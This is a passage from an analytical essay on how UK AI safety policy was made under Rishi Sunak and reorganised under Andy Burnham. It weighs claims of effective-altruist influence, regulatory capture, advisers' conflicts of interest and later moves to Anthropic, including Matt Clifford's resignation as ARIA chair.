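No 10 and DSIT both seem to have been against legislating. DSIT had argued against specific rules for foundation models in March, before Sunak turned to safety, and the evidence does not show that No 10 stopped it from legislating.

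DSIT later shifted its position slightly. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it said it expected that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the most capable general-purpose systems, but that the existing approach was enough for now. That spring the Financial Times reported that DSIT officials had started work on legislation, but Sunak called an election before that work produced any result. DSIT therefore drafted the policy throughout, within limits that Sunak had set publicly and that its own ministers had shown no sign of opposing. Labour promised binding rules at that election and had still not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, so reluctance to legislate was not unique to Sunak's No 10.

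### Was central control a good idea?

The main argument for centralising AI policy in No 10 is speed. Sunak announced the summit in June and held it in November, and Clifford said it had to happen quickly because companies would release much more powerful models in 2024. A prime minister can also get company bosses and foreign leaders to attend more easily than a junior minister can. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* pointed out that concrete announcements had not been guaranteed.

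On the other hand, policy that depends on a prime minister's enthusiasm may not survive a change of prime minister. AISI did survive, but this is weak evidence for central control because the institute was part of a department, with its own staff and a promise of funding beyond the election. These all came from the parts of the arrangement that Sunak had not centralised.

Critics could also say that the focus on frontier AI led DSIT to neglect its other work. Sunak had discussed deepfakes with Elon Musk just after the summit. When Clark asked Mian six days later whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election, Mian did not know. Clark also complained that public bodies had filed only six reports in over a year under a voluntary standard for disclosing how they use algorithms. Mian answered that Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was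 considering bills on digital markets and data protection.

Clark's examples show gaps, but No 10 may not have caused them. DSIT left the algorithm standard out of its white paper in March, before Sunak began pushing frontier safety. A new department with too much to do could have left these gaps anyway.

### Burnham's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham centralised AI policy much more formally. He broke up DSIT, moving science to the business department and digital government to the culture department. AI went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

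This office houses a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and leads on the use of AI in public services. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce reports to the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* sets out these arrangements and says that responsibility for AISI "will move" to the new office. The government's list of departmental changes puts the institute in the Cabinet Office, which announced Jade Leung's appointment as the institute's vice-chair in September. The two descriptions of where the institute sits are compatible, because the new office and the Cabinet Office overlap so much.

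The government said AI would be at the centre of government "for the first time". That is a little unfair to Sunak, who spent a great deal of his own time on AI, but it is accurate about the formal structure, since he left responsibility for AI with DSIT.

Some doubt the new arrangement will work better. An opinion piece in The Spectator attributed the break-up to ministers' rivalry over DSIT's functions and Romeo's wish for more control over AI. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* described the result as "centralisation without consolidation", because online safety and digital delivery now sit in the culture department. So does the Incubator for AI, even though the new taskforce is supposed to lead on AI use in public services. Dunlop argues that Burnham should have given DSIT more backing instead. She points out that the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees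 the government's online services, also struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

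## The dispute over outside influence and conflicts of interest

Critics have accused the people around Sunak of belonging to a narrow circle preoccupied with extreme risks, holding investments in the AI industry, and later taking jobs in it. They often treat these accusations as one, but each needs different evidence. An adviser can sincerely fear an AI catastrophe and have no shares in the industry, and even an adviser who does own shares may not let them affect a decision.

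### Effective altruism and the taskforce

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members think that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do so, and its funders have paid for research on the subject. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, compiled a briefing on the movement's links to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The non-profit made the same case in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, published in Byline Times.

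The Citizens argued that the summit focused on a far-off apocalypse while AI systems were already causing harm through bias and disinformation. It blamed the combined influence of effective altruists and large technology companies. In its view, talk of doom helps the companies by distracting from their present failings and making it easier to shut out new competitors.

Much of the evidence concerned two researchers on the taskforce, Paul Christiano and David Krueger. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was a technical adviser to the funder and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center, one of the government's partners for the summit. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the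 movement. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" this money, but the briefing says only that he received funding, and grants to academics normally pay for research. The Citizens also counted about $10 million that Google had given since 2016 to Mila, the research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

These links were close enough to justify asking whether the taskforce heard from people with other views, but they do not explain why Sunak changed his emphasis. He discussed existential threats with company heads in May 2023, before Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair, so the people Hogarth later recruited could have reinforced the new agenda but probably did not start it. The briefing and the article are poor evidence about advisers inside No 10 because neither mentions Henry de Zoete or the Policy Unit.

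A simpler explanation is that Sunak took warnings about AI seriously, which he could have done without any effective altruists on his staff. By the time he announced the summit, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed the statement on extinction risk, and policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The government's own papers on frontier AI risks are weaker evidence for this explanation because they came out in October, months after Sunak's change of emphasis.

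Matt Clifford disputed the claim that the summit had ignored present harms. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the summit's roundtables had covered bias and discrimination, and that the organisers also regarded electoral interference and misinformation as safety problems. He rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. This is a good answer to the claim that social harms were missing from the agenda, but it is less convincing about the summit's priorities, since its agreement with companies on testing covered only the most extreme risks.

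The charge that companies captured the agenda is harder to settle. In September 2023 Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned a House of Lords committee of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", meaning that regulation would come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. He said large technology companies had an interest in keeping their systems closed to avoid disruption by new rivals. But he also called the worries about security and misuse "serious and important", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with its own interest in the matter as an investor in start-ups, warned the same inquiry about a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses.

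Sunak passed no law on frontier AI, so if the leading companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors, they did not get them from him. His team also asked the companies for their model weights, the thing they least wanted to hand over. But voluntary commitments were convenient for the companies, and a government captured by them might have chosen the same approach. The outcome fits several explanations, including DSIT's earlier view that such a law would be premature.

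The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) made a more persuasive version of the charge. It called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", and said capture could happen without any lobbying if officials lacked technical knowledge and relied on a small pool of private experts, and that groupthink could have similar effects. The committee wanted DSIT to have people outside the group that wrote its policies challenge them systematically, and to measure how new rules affected competition. When the committee asked the minister what DSIT was doing about the problem, he offered no stronger safeguards.

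The committee also concluded that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). One can agree with that without believing that anyone captured policymaking. Sunak's circle was small and probably heard too much from people who already shared its worries.

### Advisers' investments

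Hogarth had the most obvious conflict of interest because he owned part of Anthropic, whose models his taskforce was supposed to examine. DSIT judged that his stakes in three other AI companies, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, also fell directly within the taskforce's work.

When the government announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to sell holdings of this kind. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT had not considered a problem. The sales used the price on the date he became chair, whenever they took place, which prevented him from profiting from any rise in value that his work had helped to cause. He kept his stake in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from it.

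Hogarth also agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. He remained a partner in his investment fund, Plural, but stayed out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. These terms were fairly strict and probably cost him a good deal of money.

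Most of this was not public at the time. The House of Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and DSIT's most senior official in private, and was reassured that the government took the matter seriously. It found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it complained that the government had published too little about the safeguards and had set no deadline for confirming they were complete. It recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment. DSIT first published Hogarth's interests in October 2024, 16 months after he started.

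Clifford's financial ties are harder to assess. The Citizens pointed out that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Hassabis welcomed the summit in the government's press release, and Clifford then helped prepare it. Clifford took a sabbatical from the company for the job, which dealt with the competing demands on his time, but he would still have had reason to stay on good terms with his investors.

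DSIT first published Clifford's interests in October 2024, nearly a year after the summit. By February 2025 his list included about 40 direct investments, including the defence technology company Helsing and the San Francisco Compute Company, as well as shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. He may not have held all of these in 2023. DSIT also recorded that a member of his family was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had been seconded to the department.

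The detailed restrictions in the same document applied to his later appointment as Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities, not to his summit job. In the later post he could make no new investments in AI companies and had to stay out of decisions about existing investments and all public procurement. He also had to recuse himself from Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left. DSIT lists no comparable terms for 2023. The code for board members of public bodies required him to declare any interest of his own or of close family that might conflict with his duties, a much weaker safeguard than making him sell shares.

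The government promised that other taskforce appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts, and that people leaving would be subject to the standard rules on taking outside jobs. The Citizens asked DSIT what that meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but DSIT did not answer. Special advisers and ordinary civil servants such as de Zoete must also declare to their departments any private interests that could conflict with their work. De Zoete's many start-up investments made this duty important in his case, though the critics paid them no attention.

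A declared interest is a reason to check someone's decisions, but it does not show that any of them were corrupt. To show that, a critic would need to find a decision that Hogarth or Clifford took part in, that helped a company they had a stake in, and that disinterested colleagues would probably not have made. Neither The Citizens nor the Lords committee identified such a decision. DSIT has not published a record of when Hogarth recused himself, so outsiders must largely trust that the arrangements worked.

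### Later jobs at Anthropic

Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, joined Anthropic in May 2025. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company later that year, and Clifford became its managing director of international affairs in September 2026.

Sunak had to seek advice on the job from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed the jobs that former ministers and senior officials planned to take. ACOBA's letter, *Business appointment application* (2025), called him "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and said some of his policies could be seen as helping a company such as Anthropic. But the committee found no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job, and concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

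ACOBA relied mainly on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. Both said he had never met Anthropic one to one, although its chief executive attended the May 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. This is fairly good evidence against a personal favour to Anthropic, but weaker evidence about decisions that helped the leading AI companies as a group.

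For two years from his last day in office, Sunak was not to:

- lobby the UK government for Anthropic or use his contacts there to its advantage
- initiate any contact with the government on its behalf
- advise it on bids for government work or contracts with the government
- advise it on anything except strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, and then only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister

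ACOBA also told him never to use privileged information from his time in office. The other restrictions ended in July 2026, only about ten months after its letter.

Sunak told ACOBA that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He said he was a natural fit because of his 14 years in finance, his knowledge of technology and his understanding of geopolitics, rather than his time in office. That is hard to accept in full, since many people have a background in finance and technology but very few have been prime minister. He also said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up, which makes personal enrichment a less likely motive.

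Booth-Smith's job is more outward-facing than Sunak's, which was supposed to be internal. According to his Bennett School biography, he is head of external affairs and deals with policy and outside organisations on the governance of advanced AI. ACOBA attached conditions to his appointment too. ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) dates his departure from No 10 to May 2024, but the Bennett School gives July. He may have left government to work on the election campaign, which began in May. By either date, he joined the company within a year of leaving No 10.

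Clifford's move caused the most trouble, because he planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from matters involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided procurement and programme spending. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the company had agreed this with ARIA and the business ministry.

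Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister two days after the announcement. In the letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described Clifford's new job as "a global lobbying role" and said that keeping both posts would be "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, what would protect ARIA's independence and its commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

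Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fair transition to AI, made the point about information more bluntly in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, and Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Recusal does not help much, because Clifford could not forget what he had already read.

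Clifford resigned as chair within days, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the resignation as his own decision (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since people under pressure often resign before they are asked to. Onwurah said that questions remained (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

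The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford would now stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these arrangements but told officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's processes. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal.

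The ARIA dispute concerned two jobs that Clifford would have held at the same time in 2026, and is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2023. He joined Anthropic almost three years after the summit, having worked for a Labour government in between. He said he joined because people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how AI is used and Anthropic took that seriously, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

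A later job can show that a company values someone's knowledge, contacts or opinions, but not when the company became interested or whether the person expected an offer while in government. Anthropic may have hired people who already agreed with it about the risks of AI. To cast real doubt on the earlier advice, critics would need evidence of early talks about a job or of unusual favours to the company.

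Advisers who know that AI companies pay well may avoid annoying any of them, even if no company has made an offer, and ACOBA's test could not detect this. Nothing shows that it happened under Sunak, but it would have left few traces. Darling wants a compulsory cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to the companies affected by it. A long period would reduce the temptation but make it harder to recruit someone like Clifford, who left his company for three months and expected to go straight back. ACOBA closed in October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Barton, Philip*, and a new system has replaced it.
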